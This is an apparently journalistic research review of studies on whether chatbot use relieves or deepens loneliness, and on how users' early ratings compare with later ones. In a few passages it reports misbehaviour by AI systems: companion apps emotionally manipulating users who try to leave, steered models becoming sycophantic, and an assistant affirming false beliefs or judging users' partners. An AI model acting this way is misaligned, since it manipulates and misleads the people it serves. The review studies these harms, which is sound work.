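The forecasts are likely low partly because people don't expect a machine to make them feel heard. To test what produces the relief, De Freitas and colleagues gave 1,381 people one of three chatbots, all based on GPT-4. After 15 minutes, loneliness fell by 8.7 points with a caring companion and 2.1 points with a formal assistant, but did not fall with a bot that could only do simple tasks such as arithmetic and grammar. People rated how heard they felt at 71 out of 100 with the companion, 25 with the assistant and 12 with the simple bot. In a statistical analysis, feeling heard explained more of the companion's advantage than its conversational skill did.

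The researchers didn't ask for forecasts in that experiment, but the results suggest how a newcomer could misjudge a companion. If Hanna has only used a customer-service bot, she may know fairly accurately how little comfort that kind of chatbot gives and wrongly expect just as little from a companion.

Another experiment tested whether asking about loneliness beforehand had created the effect. Participants answered only afterwards, and those who had talked to the companion scored 25.6 for loneliness, compared with 36.9 for those who had used the simple bot.

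Raveendhran and Foulk (2026), in *Judged by Humans, Comforted by Machines*, tested how a chatbot's empathy compared with what people expected. About 500 people rated AI's capacity for empathy at 2.77 out of 7 and humans' at 6.18. They all then described an unpleasant encounter to the same chatbot, but half believed it was a trained hotline worker. Afterwards they rated its empathy on a scale where 50 meant "as empathetic as I expected". People who knew it was an AI gave it 71.9 on average, and those who thought it was a person gave it 65.5.

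In a second experiment with the same chatbot design, the scores were only 59.3 and 50.1, so the size of the surprise is uncertain. The question also relies on people remembering what they had expected, and some may have used it just to say the chat was good. Exceeding a low expectation also doesn't mean the support was better than a human's. In Raveendhran and Foulk's last experiment, which used real human partners, people rated support from AI and from humans as about equally effective.

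People can expect little empathy from a machine and still expect a decent conversation. In *AI conversation partners exceed expectations and elicit less anticipatory anxiety*, participants had spoken conversations with both AI agents and humans. They expected to like the two about equally, but liked the AI conversations more and felt better after them. The study asked people to predict their experience before each conversation and report it afterwards, so it doesn't depend on their memory of what they had expected.

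Two other studies seem relevant but did not test whether people can forecast their feelings. *Increasing happiness through conversations with artificial intelligence* (Rutledge, 2025) found that people were happier after talking to a chatbot than after writing a journal entry, and linked this to "sentiment prediction errors". Those errors came from a computer model of the conversation's emotional tone, not from participants' forecasts. In *Chatbots as social companions* (2023), regular users of companion chatbots said the relationships were good for their social health, while non-users thought such relationships were harmful. The non-users may be too pessimistic, but people harmed by a companion may also have stopped using it and so be missing from the group of regular users.

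### Attachment and longer use

De Freitas describes a survey in which Replika users expected to mourn losing their AI companion more than losing any other technology they were asked about, but less than losing a pet. The survey did not measure how they felt after an actual loss. Research on impact bias suggests that they may overestimate how long they would grieve. However, Reddit posts became sadder after Replika removed its erotic roleplay feature, and some users longed for their old companion. People who post about a loss are probably more upset than most, so these posts can't show how accurate the survey forecasts were.

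Predicting how attached they will become to an AI is a different and harder task for new users. In the *Longitudinal Study on Social and Emotional Use of AI Conversational Agent* (2025), 45 of 89 active users reported feeling more attached to AI at the end than at the start. This result doesn't include their predictions, so it doesn't show whether the change surprised them. *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships* (2025) describes a month-long trial in which participants said, as they left, whether they expected to miss the AI. The trial couldn't check these predictions because they were about life after it ended.

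Many people never try to predict how an AI will make them feel. Shi, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *Stumbling Into AI Emotional Dependence*, argue that emotional support from AI often begins by accident, during ordinary tasks. Someone who asks for help with a tense email to a colleague may end up talking about how angry she is, and the reply may be kinder than she expected. Beforehand, she had only considered whether the assistant could write a good email. About a quarter of users in a US survey said they had turned to AI for emotional support.

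None of these studies compares people's forecasts with how they felt after months of use. The longest direct comparison lasted a week. Hanna may be underestimating how comforting her first chat will be, but nobody has tested forecasts like the one she is making about the end of term. Researchers could test them by adding a few forecasting questions to the first survey of a long trial.

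## What do weeks and months of AI use do to loneliness?

In most studies lasting weeks or months, AI use has left people about as lonely as before or slightly lonelier. None of these studies compared users' forecasts with the results. Hanna can learn from them what an accurate prediction about the end of term would look like, but not whether people in her position make one.

### Trials that assign people to chat

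In *A Longitudinal Randomized Control Study of Companion Chatbot Use*, Guingrich and Graziano (2025) randomly assigned 183 adults to spend at least ten minutes a day for 21 days either chatting with Replika or playing word games such as Wordle. Participants sent time-stamped screenshots as proof and did their task on an average of 6.6 days a week. The 155 people who finished the study filled in a 20-question loneliness scale four times. The two groups never differed significantly in loneliness or on a broader scale of social health.

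With fewer than 80 finishers in each group, a trial like this can reliably detect only effects of about 0.45 standard deviations or more, over twice the drop in loneliness that De Freitas and colleagues measured right after a chat. So a large effect on loneliness is unlikely, but the trial could easily have missed a small one.

The groups did differ in how much they wanted company. On a five-point scale, the Replika users' desire to connect with others averaged 1.95 after a week, compared with 1.46 for the people playing word games. The gap was similar after two weeks and had disappeared by the end. The chats may have made people more interested in company or left them unsatisfied.

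Participants also rated how the chatbot had affected their relationships with other people. Those who saw it as more humanlike believed it had helped these relationships more, with a correlation of 0.71 by the last day, but they scored no better on the social health scale. The first survey left out the rating question because nobody had tried the task yet, though it could have asked participants to predict the effect.

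*Is a Random Human Peer Better Than a Highly Supportive Chatbot* (Li, Folk and colleagues, 2026) reports another trial, with 296 first-semester university students in much the same situation as Hanna. For two weeks, some texted a randomly chosen first-year student every day, others chatted with Sam, a chatbot designed to be an ideal supportive friend, and the rest wrote one sentence a day in a journal. Only the students who texted another person became less lonely, according to UBC's *Texting with a stranger beats a chatbot at easing loneliness* (2026), and Sam did no better than the journal.

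Sam did improve students' mood, however. They felt less negative after talking to it than other students did after writing in the journal. A student who judged Sam by how she felt after each chat could reasonably have thought it was working.

Li says the researchers thought the chatbot, Sam, might help as much as the fellow student, but it didn't. Sam expressed more empathy than the human partners did, but students were more likely to return that empathy when their partner was a person. Li suspects that people need to give support as well as receive it.

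De Freitas raises other possible explanations. The human pairs had met briefly in person before they started texting, and it is unclear whether Sam remembered earlier conversations. A fellow student can also introduce someone to other people, which a chatbot can't do. Elizabeth Dunn, the study's senior author, points out that students have plenty of chances to meet people, so a chatbot might do more for someone isolated, such as an elderly person living alone.

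After the trial, the students who had texted a person were the most likely to continue, followed by the chatbot users and then the journal writers. Once they had some experience, their choices matched the results fairly well.

In a larger trial, *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Extended Chatbot Use*, Fang, Liu and colleagues (2025) had 981 people use a chatbot for four weeks. They randomly assigned people to text, a neutral voice or an engaging voice, and to personal, non-personal or open-ended conversations. Neither the mode nor the type of conversation made a significant difference to loneliness, time with other people, emotional dependence on the AI or problematic use. But everyone in the trial used a chatbot, so it can't show how they would have fared without one.

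Within every group, people who used the chatbot more had worse outcomes. But Fang and colleagues did not assign the amount of use, so a bad month could have caused both the heavy use and the loneliness.

By far the largest trial, by Fréget, Reshef and Senik, found that personal conversations with AI made people lonelier. It followed more than 12,000 French adults for four weeks, according to *Talking to a bot might feel good in the moment* (Osmonbekov, 2026). A trial of that size can detect effects too small to detect among 155 people, which may be why it found harm where smaller trials found no difference.

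One app did reduce loneliness. In *AI for Proactive Mental Health*, Cachia, Zhao and colleagues (2026) randomly assigned 486 undergraduates at three American colleges to either a waiting list or six weeks' access to Flourish, a wellbeing app with a chatbot called Sunnie. Loneliness fell in both groups over the term, but slightly faster among students with the app (p = 0.038). These students also had more positive feelings by the sixth week (effect size 0.33). Negative feelings, depression and anxiety did not change significantly.

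Through its conversations, Sunnie suggests activities such as paying someone a compliment or having a meaningful conversation. Cachia and colleagues suspect these real-world activities account for part of the fall in loneliness. That would make Flourish very different from a companion app designed to keep people talking to it.

However, the evidence for Flourish is weaker than it looks. Students on the waiting list were given no other activity, so some of the apparent benefit could have come from feeling supported or from wanting to give the researchers good news. Two of the six authors are employees and directors of the company that makes the app, and a third, De Freitas, advises it and owns shares in it. The other three, who ran the data collection, declared no conflicts of interest.

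### Following users for a year

For *How Does Turning to AI for Companionship Predict Loneliness and Vice Versa?* (2026), Dunigan Folk and Elizabeth Dunn surveyed adults in Britain, the United States, Canada and Australia four times over 12 months. Hedrih reports in *Turning to chatbots when lonely may exacerbate feelings of loneliness, study finds* (2026) that 2,149 people completed at least one survey and 979 completed all four. At any given time, 26% to 30% of them were using chatbots socially, such as for regular conversation or advice on life decisions.

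Folk and Dunn measured loneliness in two ways. First, they asked people a single question about how emotionally isolated they had felt over the past four months. People who felt more isolated tended to use chatbots more four months later, and people whose use had increased tended to feel more isolated four months after that. The second measure covered social connection more broadly. People with less connection also tended to increase their chatbot use, but more use didn't predict a later loss of connection.

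The results may differ partly because the measures cover different things. Someone can have a family, colleagues and a full calendar and still feel that nobody really knows her. A chatbot could deepen that feeling without making her less connected overall.

The broader measure is also more stable, so four months may be too short for a small effect to show up. It can change, since people who had been through a break-up felt less connected at the next survey. If chatbot use also reduces connection, its effect is probably much smaller than a break-up's.

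The result for emotional isolation could also be a fluke. Answers to a single question are noisy, and Folk and Dunn warn that their analyses were exploratory. The evidence that lonely people turn to chatbots is stronger than the evidence that chatbots make them lonelier, because only the first pattern appeared on both measures.

A study of people who already used AI companions produced a similar pattern. In *Living with AI Companions*, Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2026) surveyed 1,182 American users of Character.AI, an app for chatting with invented characters, and surveyed 439 of them again about a year later. People who used chatbots more intensively at the second survey had lower wellbeing, after the researchers adjusted for wellbeing at the first. They also spent less time with other people in person, which accounted for much of the link between chatbot use and wellbeing.

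The researchers interpret this as displacement, meaning that time with the AI replaces time with people. By their estimates, one standard deviation more chatbot use went with 0.17 standard deviations less time with people, and one standard deviation more time with people went with about 0.14 higher wellbeing. The size of the whole pathway is the product of the two:

0.17 × 0.14 ≈ 0.02 standard deviations of wellbeing

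This effect is very small, and the chatbot may not have caused it. Zhang and colleagues measured time with other people only in the second survey, alongside the chatbot use thought to have reduced it. Someone might instead have started chatting more with the chatbot because their friends had moved away.

Another problem is that 63% of participants did not return. Most of them had simply left the recruitment platform, but the people who did return had started with lower wellbeing and had used chatbots less intensively than those who didn't. The researchers adjusted for such differences, but they couldn't adjust for ones they hadn't measured.

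Users' habits also changed over the year. About a quarter of the participants who returned had stopped using chatbots. Those who had used them most intensively at the start were using them more for companionship a year later. A user who signs up for entertainment could therefore correctly predict their first month of use but not foresee how they would use the chatbot by the twelfth.

There's little sign so far that people with few friends gain the most from an AI companion. Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Interaction with AI Companions and Psychological Well-being*, surveyed 1,131 Character.AI users once. Those with fewer close ties were more likely to use it mainly for companionship, and people who did so had lower wellbeing. If a companion made up for missing friends, having few friends should have mattered less to the wellbeing of people who used one this way. The researchers found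 no evidence that it did, although the margin of error leaves room for a modest benefit.

Diyi Yang, whose lab ran the survey, makes a stronger claim in Stanford HAI's *AI Companions May Worsen Loneliness for Vulnerable Users, Stanford Study Finds* (2026), saying that in many cases people feel lonelier engaging with AI. The survey can't establish that because it questioned people only once.

Yuan, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Mental Health Impacts of AI Companions*, compared the Reddit posts of 3,451 Replika users from the year before and the year after they first wrote in a Replika forum. They compared the changes with those of similar Reddit users, including people who discussed voice assistants such as Alexa. Replika users came to write more about loneliness and suicidal thoughts, but also more about other people. A Replika forum is a natural place to talk about being lonely, so their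 language may have changed more than their feelings did.

### Giving up an assistant used for practical tasks

In the deactivation experiment by Zhao and colleagues, 84% of the 625 participants used ChatGPT most often for productivity, and only 3.2% of the topics in their conversations concerned relationships or personal reflection. Even so, people who gave up AI for fourteen days became less lonely than people who gave it up for one day. The differences below are in standard deviations, and a minus sign means that the fourteen-day group scored lower.

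| Outcome | Fourteen-day group compared with one-day group | p |
|---|---|---|
| Loneliness during the two weeks | −0.10 | 0.028 |
| Frequency of in-person contact | +0.18 | 0.019 |
| Social support | +0.10 | 0.015 |
| Satisfaction with social contact | +0.14 | 0.053 |
| Daily time spent working | −0.05 | 0.576 |
| Loneliness two weeks after the trial | −0.16 | 0.016 |
| Emotional state two weeks after the trial | +0.08 | 0.294 |

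An effect of 0.10 means about 54% of the fourteen-day group would do better than the average person in the one-day group. Given the margin of error, the true effect could plausibly be anywhere from about 0.01 to 0.19, well below the 0.3 the trial was designed to detect. When a study is too small to detect an effect reliably, statistically significant results tend to be overestimates, so the true effect may well be below 0.10.

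Participants' daily reports also showed more contact with other people, and the gap between the groups widened over the two weeks. Participants were a little less lonely, but their mood and general wellbeing did not change significantly during the trial or afterwards. Anyone who judged the break by their mood would probably have missed the benefit.

Two weeks after the trial, the difference in loneliness remained. The fourteen-day group also reported using AI less than the one-day group, although the usage records that some participants shared showed no significant difference. The lasting effect could therefore have come from using AI less, or from friendships that people had renewed during the break.

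Dropout was still uneven at the follow-up, when 76% of the fourteen-day group took part, compared with 66% of the one-day group. Money may be part of the reason, because the fourteen-day group could earn an $80 bonus for staying off AI and the one-day group only $5.71. If the people who kept answering surveys for so little were mostly those with not much to do in the evenings, the one-day group would look lonelier than it was, which would exaggerate the benefit of the longer break. The researchers got similar results for the two-week period when they gave more weight to the kinds of people who tended to drop out, but this helps only if they measured the characteristics that mattered.

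People who relied on ChatGPT to keep their jobs or to cope at night would probably have refused the $40 a week, and they might have found stopping much harder. Many of the people who accepted may already have wanted a break.

People who had had a ChatGPT account for longer benefited more from stopping, but their daily time on it made no difference. Zhao and colleagues suggest that AI becomes more embedded in people's routines over the years. If so, trials that introduce new users to a chatbot for three or four weeks may end before most of the effect appears.

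### Why users could miss this side effect

When Hanna predicts how revising pharmacology with her chatbot will affect her, she thinks about her exam marks. Without the chatbot, she would sometimes have to ask another student how to work out a dose. They might complain about the lecturer for five minutes and then go for lunch. With the chatbot, she gets her answer but the lunch never happens, and she can't notice its absence because nobody ever suggested it.

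Some participants in the deactivation trial described the reverse of this. During the break, they asked relatives for recipes or discussed ideas with colleagues when they would normally have asked an AI. Each of these exchanges is trivial, and people choosing an assistant are unlikely to consider how many of them it will replace, or that they help keep loneliness away.

A user could also reasonably predict the opposite, because finishing her work faster with AI should leave her more time for friends. But the people who gave up AI did not report working significantly longer, so there was no clear sign that it had been saving them time. The estimate is too imprecise to rule out a modest saving.

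At the end of the trial, 42% of the comments from the fourteen-day group described little or no change in their social lives, and about as many described an improvement. Only 7.7% mentioned turning to people for help or company they would otherwise have sought from AI. Because the average effect was so small, many of the people who reported little or no change may have been right.

The trial did not test forecasts, so it is unknown whether users could have predicted any of this. Participants might have guessed correctly that they would see more people, or they might have expected only to save time typing.

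### How relief and loneliness fit together

A chatbot can relieve someone's loneliness after each chat and still make them lonelier over weeks or months. Suppose a chat lowers Hanna's loneliness by 6 points for two hours each evening. Spread over 16 waking hours, that lowers her daily average by 0.75 points. Now suppose she also sees other people a little less because she has the chatbot, which makes her 1 point lonelier all day. On average, she is then 0.25 points lonelier than she would be without the chatbot.

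These numbers are invented, but they show why short and long studies can disagree. Experiments on single chats would find the 6 points, while longer studies would mostly find the 1. The trial with Sam found a better mood after chats but no change in loneliness over two weeks.

Folk told 404 Media that chatbots may be "social junk food", which feels good at the time but nourishes people less than human relationships do. The comparison suggests that chatting might reduce a person's desire for company, but in the first two weeks of the Replika trial, the chatbot users wanted company more than the other group did. Chatbots may displace human contact more by removing occasions for it, such as the question Hanna no longer asks another student, than by reducing people's desire for it.

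Companion apps may also displace human relationships by making conversations hard to leave. De Freitas cites an audit of five major companion platforms, all of which used emotional manipulation when people tried to end a conversation. One character told the user, "I exist solely for you, remember?" He suggests that such appeals could lead users to give a companion the care they would otherwise give other people, but nobody has tested this directly.

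Displacement can't explain all of the bad results, because some people were lonely before they started using chatbots. Their earlier loneliness could explain much of the low wellbeing among companion users in the Character.AI surveys, and some of the problems among heavy users in the trial by Fang and colleagues. It can't explain the deactivation result or the French one, because the researchers in those trials assigned participants to groups at random.

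An average close to zero can also include people who gain and people who lose. Yuan and colleagues interviewed 15 users, who described companions as a source of social confidence but also as a reason to withdraw. The effect probably depends most on what the chats replace. A man who talks to Replika when he would otherwise be watching television has little human contact to lose. Hanna has more to lose, because she has a sister to call and a lecture hall full of students who are also new to the city.

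Friends and relatives can lose out too. If Hanna stops calling her sister, a trial that measures only users won't detect her sister's loss. Hanna could overlook that loss too, even if she forecast her own loneliness perfectly.

A prediction that her loneliness will barely change would fit most of these results better than her forecast of a 5-point fall, though there is some risk that she will end up slightly lonelier. In the trial with Sam, the students who became less lonely were texting someone on the same campus.

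## Do users' first ratings of an assistant match their later ones?

Hanna could try the chatbot for a week and cancel if she doesn't like it, rather than rely on a forecast alone. This works if her first impression is a good guide to what she will think of it later.

The best evidence on this comes from *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships*. In this trial, Hannah Rose Kirk and colleagues had British adults rate an AI model after every conversation for four weeks. The trial compares early ratings with later ones, but it doesn't test whether participants could predict their later ratings, because the researchers didn't ask them to.

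### A model with adjustable warmth

Of the 2,028 people who signed up, 1,996 had at least one conversation, and 91% of those stayed to the end. Participants talked to the AI for five to ten minutes each weekday. The researchers randomly assigned some to discuss their feelings and personal lives, and the rest to debate British government policy. They also varied whether the model could draw on earlier conversations.

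They mainly varied how relationship-seeking the model was. A relationship-seeking AI acts like a friend. It jokes, displays emotion, confides things about itself and shows interest in a bond with the user.

A language model turns text into long lists of numbers, which pass through a series of layers before the model produces its next word. The researchers collected about 16,000 examples, each pairing a friendly reply with a formal reply to the same message. From most of these they computed one fixed list of numbers, called a steering vector. Adding it to the model's own numbers at the 31st layer made friendly replies more likely, and subtracting it made formal ones more likely:

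adjusted numbers = original numbers + λ × steering vector

The five settings of λ were −1, −0.5, 0, 0.5 and 1. The model was cold and formal at −1, behaved normally at 0, and was strongly relationship-seeking at 1.

Written instructions would have been a simpler way to make the model friendly, but users can undo them. In simulated conversations, when a user asked a model that had been given such instructions to be less friendly, its score for relationship-seeking fell by about four points on a ten-point scale. The score of a strongly steered model moved by less than a quarter of a point.

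However, steering had the side effect of making the model more sycophantic, meaning more likely to affirm users' views whether or not those views deserved it. The model's average sycophancy score rose from 37% to 89% as the steering setting increased from −1.5 to 1.5, a wider range than the trial used. Participants may therefore have been responding partly to flattery.

In a separate study, 1,506 people from the same recruitment pool had a single session with the AI and answered more questions about a month later. The researchers didn't randomly assign people to the two studies, so comparisons between the studies are weaker evidence than comparisons within each one.

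### How the ratings changed

After each conversation, participants rated how engaging, likeable and helpful the model was, from 0 to 100. In the first session, the relationship-seeking versions were 11 points ahead of the cold ones on engagingness. By the twentieth, they were only 4 points ahead. The gap closed from both sides:

- relationship-seeking versions: down 0.17 points a session, or about 3 points over 19 sessions
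- cold versions: up 0.19 points a session, or about 4 points

Users therefore preferred the same versions later as they did at first, but by a much smaller margin. That is a problem for developers who train assistants on first ratings. If both trends had continued, the cold versions would have caught up in a little over two more weeks, but trends like these often level off.

Each participant used only one version, and the average rating of a relationship-seeking version changed by just 3 points in a month. Hanna could probably predict quite well from her first impression of a friendly chatbot how engaging she would find it in week four. She is more likely to make a mistake if she tries a plainer chatbot once, finds it dull and cancels before finding out whether it would grow on her.

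Participants rated the relationship-seeking versions no more helpful than the cold ones, and this hardly changed over the month. They also favored conversations about feelings at first, rating them almost 3 points more engaging than policy debates. But these conversations were not clearly more engaging over the month as a whole, and participants found them about 4 points less helpful.

People most liked the version with friendliness set to 0.5, and the version set to 1 put some of them off. Kirk and colleagues also scored 100 AI models released between 2023 and 2025. The median model from 2025 was equivalent to a setting of about 0.27, so ordinary assistants were already fairly close to the most appealing setting.

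The trial used Llama 3.1 70B, an open model much smaller than the leading systems of the time. If smaller models become repetitive sooner, the novelty of a current assistant may wear off more slowly. The trial also paid members of the general public to take part, and people who seek out a friendly AI might stay interested longer.

### Liking and wanting

Psychologists distinguish liking, the pleasure an experience gives, from wanting, the drive to seek it again. The two usually go together, but people with severe addictions may crave a drug or a bet that they no longer much enjoy.

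To measure wanting, Kirk and colleagues asked participants each Friday how much they agreed that they felt sad that the week's conversations had finished. This sadness, which the researchers call separation distress, was 6 points higher on a 100-point scale with the relationship-seeking versions than with the cold ones. It rose by about 2 points a week on average, and slightly faster with the warmer versions, even as people found those versions less engaging.

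At the end, the researchers told participants that the servers would shut down. Participants could say goodbye to the AI or leave at once for the same pay, and 44% said goodbye, compared with 28% in the single-session study. The coldest version also got many goodbyes, so friendliness was not the only reason. Kirk and colleagues suspect that people were curious how it would respond. About 16% of those who said goodbye to the coldest version felt more negative towards it afterwards.

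After a month in the trial, participants who had used a relationship-seeking version of the assistant rated their likelihood of seeking AI companionship in future about 6 points higher than those who had used a cold one. Discussing feelings rather than politics raised this rating by about 7 points. In the single-session study, neither the version nor the topic made a detectable difference a month later. A first session may therefore give people little idea of how a month of use will change what they want.

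Kirk and colleagues then estimated whether each person's liking and wanting had risen or fallen over the month:

| | Wanted the AI more | Wanted the AI less |
|---|---|---|
| Liked it more | 44.8% | 12.7% |
| Liked it less | 23.4% | 19.1% |

The researchers consider it a possible sign of dependency that 23.4% wanted the AI more while liking it less. They estimate that one more person showed this pattern for every 20 who used a relationship-seeking version instead of a cold one. They estimate one more for every 28 who discussed feelings instead of politics, and one more for every 12 who did both.

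Based on the researchers' figures, an estimated 26% of people with a relationship-seeking version showed the pattern, compared with about 21% of people with a cold one, a difference of 5 percentage points, or one person in 20. So most people who showed it with a relationship-seeking version would probably have shown it with a cold one too. The table also counts any rise or fall, however slight.

Wanting the AI more while liking it less was also no more common than chance would predict. Wanting rose for 68.2% of participants and liking fell for 42.5%. If the two trends had been unrelated, about 29% would have shown both changes. The actual share was smaller because liking and wanting tended to rise or fall together, as they normally do.

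Sadness at the end of the week is also a narrow measure of wanting, based on a single question. Harvard's D3 research institute lists four signs of attachment: wanting to stay close to someone, distress at losing them, turning to them for comfort, and drawing enough security from them to explore the world. The question covers only distress. Much of the rise came in the last week, when participants were about to lose the AI permanently, and some may simply have been sorry that a pleasant paid routine was ending. The goodbyes and the greater interest in AI companionship also suggest that wanting grew, but the trial didn't measure whether participants used AI more afterwards.

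Growing attachment may also be innocent. In a marriage, the early excitement fades while the attachment deepens, and few people would call that dependency. Kirk and colleagues tested this explanation by checking whether participants felt increasingly connected to the AI and understood by it. These feelings fell by 1.7 points a week on average, and faster with the relationship-seeking versions. That makes the comparison with marriage less convincing, although people might also feel less understood by a small model once they knew how it tended to respond.

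### Effects on wellbeing

After a month, people who used a relationship-seeking version were no better or worse off than people who used a cold one, in either emotional health (depression, anxiety and general wellbeing) or social health (loneliness and social connection). The trial was large enough that a benefit above about 0.06 standard deviations for emotional health, or 0.13 for social health, is unlikely. Participants' mood improved by about 3 points more after a conversation with a relationship-seeking version, but that advantage shrank over the month.

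People who discussed their feelings ended with slightly worse emotional health than people who debated politics, by 0.09 standard deviations. Compared with the single-session group, those who debated politics were better off by 0.16, and those who discussed their feelings were about the same. The emotional conversations may have failed to help rather than done harm, although this comparison is between the two separate studies. Few people who hoped to feel better would have chosen to debate health service reform with a chatbot.

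### What participants' preferences predicted

Before the trial, participants described their ideal AI assistant, including how warm it should be and whether it should be more like a tool or a friend. They also answered questions about AI that acts like a person, such as whether people and AI systems may form relationships, a topic from an earlier AI Security Institute survey. Across the two studies, Kirk and colleagues classed 56% of people as enthusiasts for relationship-seeking AI and 44% as sceptics.

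The enthusiasts in the month-long trial became more attached than the sceptics and more interested in AI companionship, often by over 15 points. But they seem to have responded more strongly to every version of the AI, including the cold ones. The researchers ran 104 tests of whether particular kinds of people responded more strongly to friendly versions that discussed feelings, and none gave a reliable result. The results suggest that people who said they wanted a friendly AI would take to AI more in general, but their answers didn't predict which kind would affect them most.

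Enjoyment could also mislead people. Participants who started with worse social health found the AI less engaging than others did, but they were more interested in AI companionship at the end. If Hanna is lonely, how much she enjoys her chats may be a poor predictor of how much she'll want them. At the end of the month, 93% of participants agreed that they had enjoyed the study, although the relationship-seeking versions had not measurably improved their health on average.

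Some of the participants' beliefs about AI also changed. After a month, people who had used a relationship-seeking version rated AI systems in general 11 points higher on how conscious they seem than people who had used a cold version. They were also about 5 points more inclined to think AI really is conscious, though most people remained sceptical. The single-session study found no such change. The trial didn't record whether anyone had expected their beliefs to change, but someone deciding whether to subscribe to a chatbot is unlikely to consider that possibility.

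### Ratings and regret in real conversations

In the trial, early ratings overstated an advantage that later shrank. Users can also rate a conversation highly and come to regret it. In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) studied conversations with the AI assistant Claude. Both lead researchers worked at Anthropic, which makes Claude. They looked for what they call disempowerment potential, the risk that a conversation will lead users to believe false things, make moral judgments that aren't really their own, or act against their values. Examples include Claude confirming that strangers are spying on a user, declaring a user's partner toxic, or writing all of a user's messages to someone they are courting.

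An AI model classified 1.5 million conversations from one week in December 2025. Severe cases of each kind occurred in fewer than one conversation in a thousand. Moderate or severe cases made up about 8% of conversations about relationships and lifestyle.

The researchers analyzed a separate set of more than 500,000 interactions that users had rated with a thumbs up or thumbs down. Conversations with moderate or severe disempowerment potential got a higher share of thumbs up than average for all three kinds of risk.

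The ratings differed when a conversation showed signs that the harm had already happened. When users had acted against their values, the share of thumbs up was well below average. Many of these users had sent a message Claude wrote for them, then come back to say that it hadn't sounded like them or that they should have trusted their intuition. When users had adopted false beliefs, however, the share was above average, and most of the users whose cases the researchers summarized still held those beliefs. This may be because users can only mark a conversation down for a harm they have noticed.

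Sharma and colleagues found signs that users had acted against their values in only 0.018% of the 1.5 million conversations, or about 270. That figure is probably too low, since the researchers couldn't follow a user from one conversation to the next. The ratings come only from users who chose to give them, and they don't show how those users would have rated a more cautious reply. The pattern held across subject areas, so topic doesn't explain it, but users may have liked something else about these conversations, such as their length. The study didn't ask users for forecasts either.

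Suppose Hanna asks a chatbot to write a message to her former flatmate. She likes it and gives it a thumbs up before she sends it. The flatmate finds it stiff and doesn't reply, and by the weekend Hanna wishes she had used her own words. Unless she goes back to that conversation to complain, the company's only record of her opinion will be the thumbs up.

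## Does personal advice from an AI improve people's lives?

People with a personal problem often want sympathy and reassurance as well as information, and they want these mainly from people close to them. In *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying*, Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues (2026) asked 228 Americans to describe a situation they wanted advice on. Some then rated how important it would be to get various kinds of support from someone close to them, while others rated the same kinds of support from an AI chatbot.

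In a second experiment, researchers randomly assigned 391 people to discuss such a situation with either a sycophantic AI, which agreed with their views, or a neutral one, which presented several perspectives without taking sides. Participants rated the support they received. The figures below are effect sizes.

| Kind of support | Wanted more from someone close than from an AI | Received more from the sycophantic AI than from the neutral one |
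|---|---|---|
| Emotional (understanding and care) | 0.77 | 0.54 |
| Esteem (validation and recognition of strengths) | 0.64 | 0.73 |
| Certainty (confidence about what to do next) | 0.29 | 0.39 |
| Information (practical advice and new perspectives) | −0.04 | 0.07 |

Both differences for information could be due to chance. The sycophantic AI was no more informative than the neutral one, but it gave people more of the care and validation they would normally want from friends and family.

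People rated what would matter to them, not what they expected to get, so the importance ratings aren't forecasts. *AI emotional support is better only when chosen* did measure expectations. On average, people expected equally good advice from an AI and from a human stranger, but those with a preference expected better advice from the one they wanted to talk to. Afterwards they rated only the conversation, so the study doesn't show whether the advice did them any good.

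So far there is good evidence that people follow AI advice and like it, but very little that it leaves them better off. If Hanna asks a chatbot whether to make up with her former flatmate and it tells her to write to him, she may well do it, and she may feel that the advice helped. To find out whether it did, a researcher would have to compare her with similar people who had asked someone else, or nobody.

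### Following the advice

In *People readily follow personal advice from AI*, Luettgau, Cheung and colleagues (2025) tested the effects of a single conversation with GPT-4o. They had 2,302 British adults talk to it for 20 minutes in July 2025. The researchers randomly assigned about eight in nine participants to discuss a problem with their health, career or relationships, and the rest to chat about a hobby or interest.

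Two to three weeks later, 75.6% of the people who had discussed a problem said they had followed the AI's advice, as did 59.5% of the hobby group, whose chatbot had also made suggestions. Even among people with the most severe problems, 62% had followed the advice. People were about as likely to follow high-stakes advice (more consequential, harder to reverse or more time-consuming) as low-stakes advice.

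Most of the problems were fairly minor, however, and these figures are self-reported. The researchers also screened the chatbot's replies and replaced any that looked harmful. Without that screening, about 1% of participants would have seen at least one potentially harmful reply.

The advice brought no lasting gain in wellbeing over a chat about hobbies. Straight after the conversation, people who had discussed a problem were slightly worse off than the hobby group, by 0.09 on a combined score from ten questionnaires. One unit on such a score is usually close to a standard deviation. By the follow-up, the difference was 0.02, with a plausible range from 0.07 worse to 0.04 better. About 6% to 8% of each group had got noticeably worse on short screening tests for depression or anxiety, so the small average difference doesn't seem to hide harm to many people.

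Wellbeing had returned roughly to its starting level in both groups, which makes it less likely that both kinds of conversation had a lasting benefit. A shared benefit is still possible, since the trial had no group that didn't talk to an AI.

Asked whether the advice had made them feel better, people who had followed it gave answers about one point higher on a five-point scale than people who hadn't. The wellbeing of those who followed it had also improved more. But Luettgau and colleagues found the same two patterns in the hobby group. People who followed advice may have been ready to make a change anyway, or more eager to give the researchers good news.

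Right after the conversation, participants also said whether they intended to follow the advice, and those who intended to were more likely to report later that they had. But the trial didn't compare the benefits participants expected with the benefits they got.

A chatbot designed to improve wellbeing may do better than a general assistant. In the trial of the Flourish app by Cachia and colleagues, students with the app reported more resilience, meaning confidence that they could cope with stress, than students on the waiting list. When the researchers asked students about using the app, 58% described improved wellbeing, though this is better evidence of how they felt about Flourish than of its effect.

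### Three weeks with an AI that agrees

One conversation may be too little to change much, so Ibrahim and colleagues ran a three-week trial with 1,364 American adults. They randomly assigned people to a sycophantic AI, a neutral one, one that challenged their views, or no AI. Those with an AI had 12 conversations about personal matters. The researchers chose topics that involved possibly unwise behavior, such as ending a friendship or neglecting sleep, because agreement could do harm in those cases.

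People who talked to the sycophantic AI found the conversations more helpful, felt better after them and were more inclined to act on the advice than people who talked to the other versions. They also felt more understood, and this feeling grew over the three weeks even though the AI kept no memory between conversations. But their emotional wellbeing was no better than the others'. Feeling understood by the AI also had no detectable effect on how open people were to being wrong, whereas feeling understood by friends tends to make people more open to it.

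People who used the sycophantic AI were also slightly less satisfied with their contact with other people. They rated it 5.51 out of 7 on average, compared with 5.70 for people who used the neutral AI (d = 0.20). The two groups spent about the same amount of time with others, so the sycophantic AI did not seem to displace human contact.

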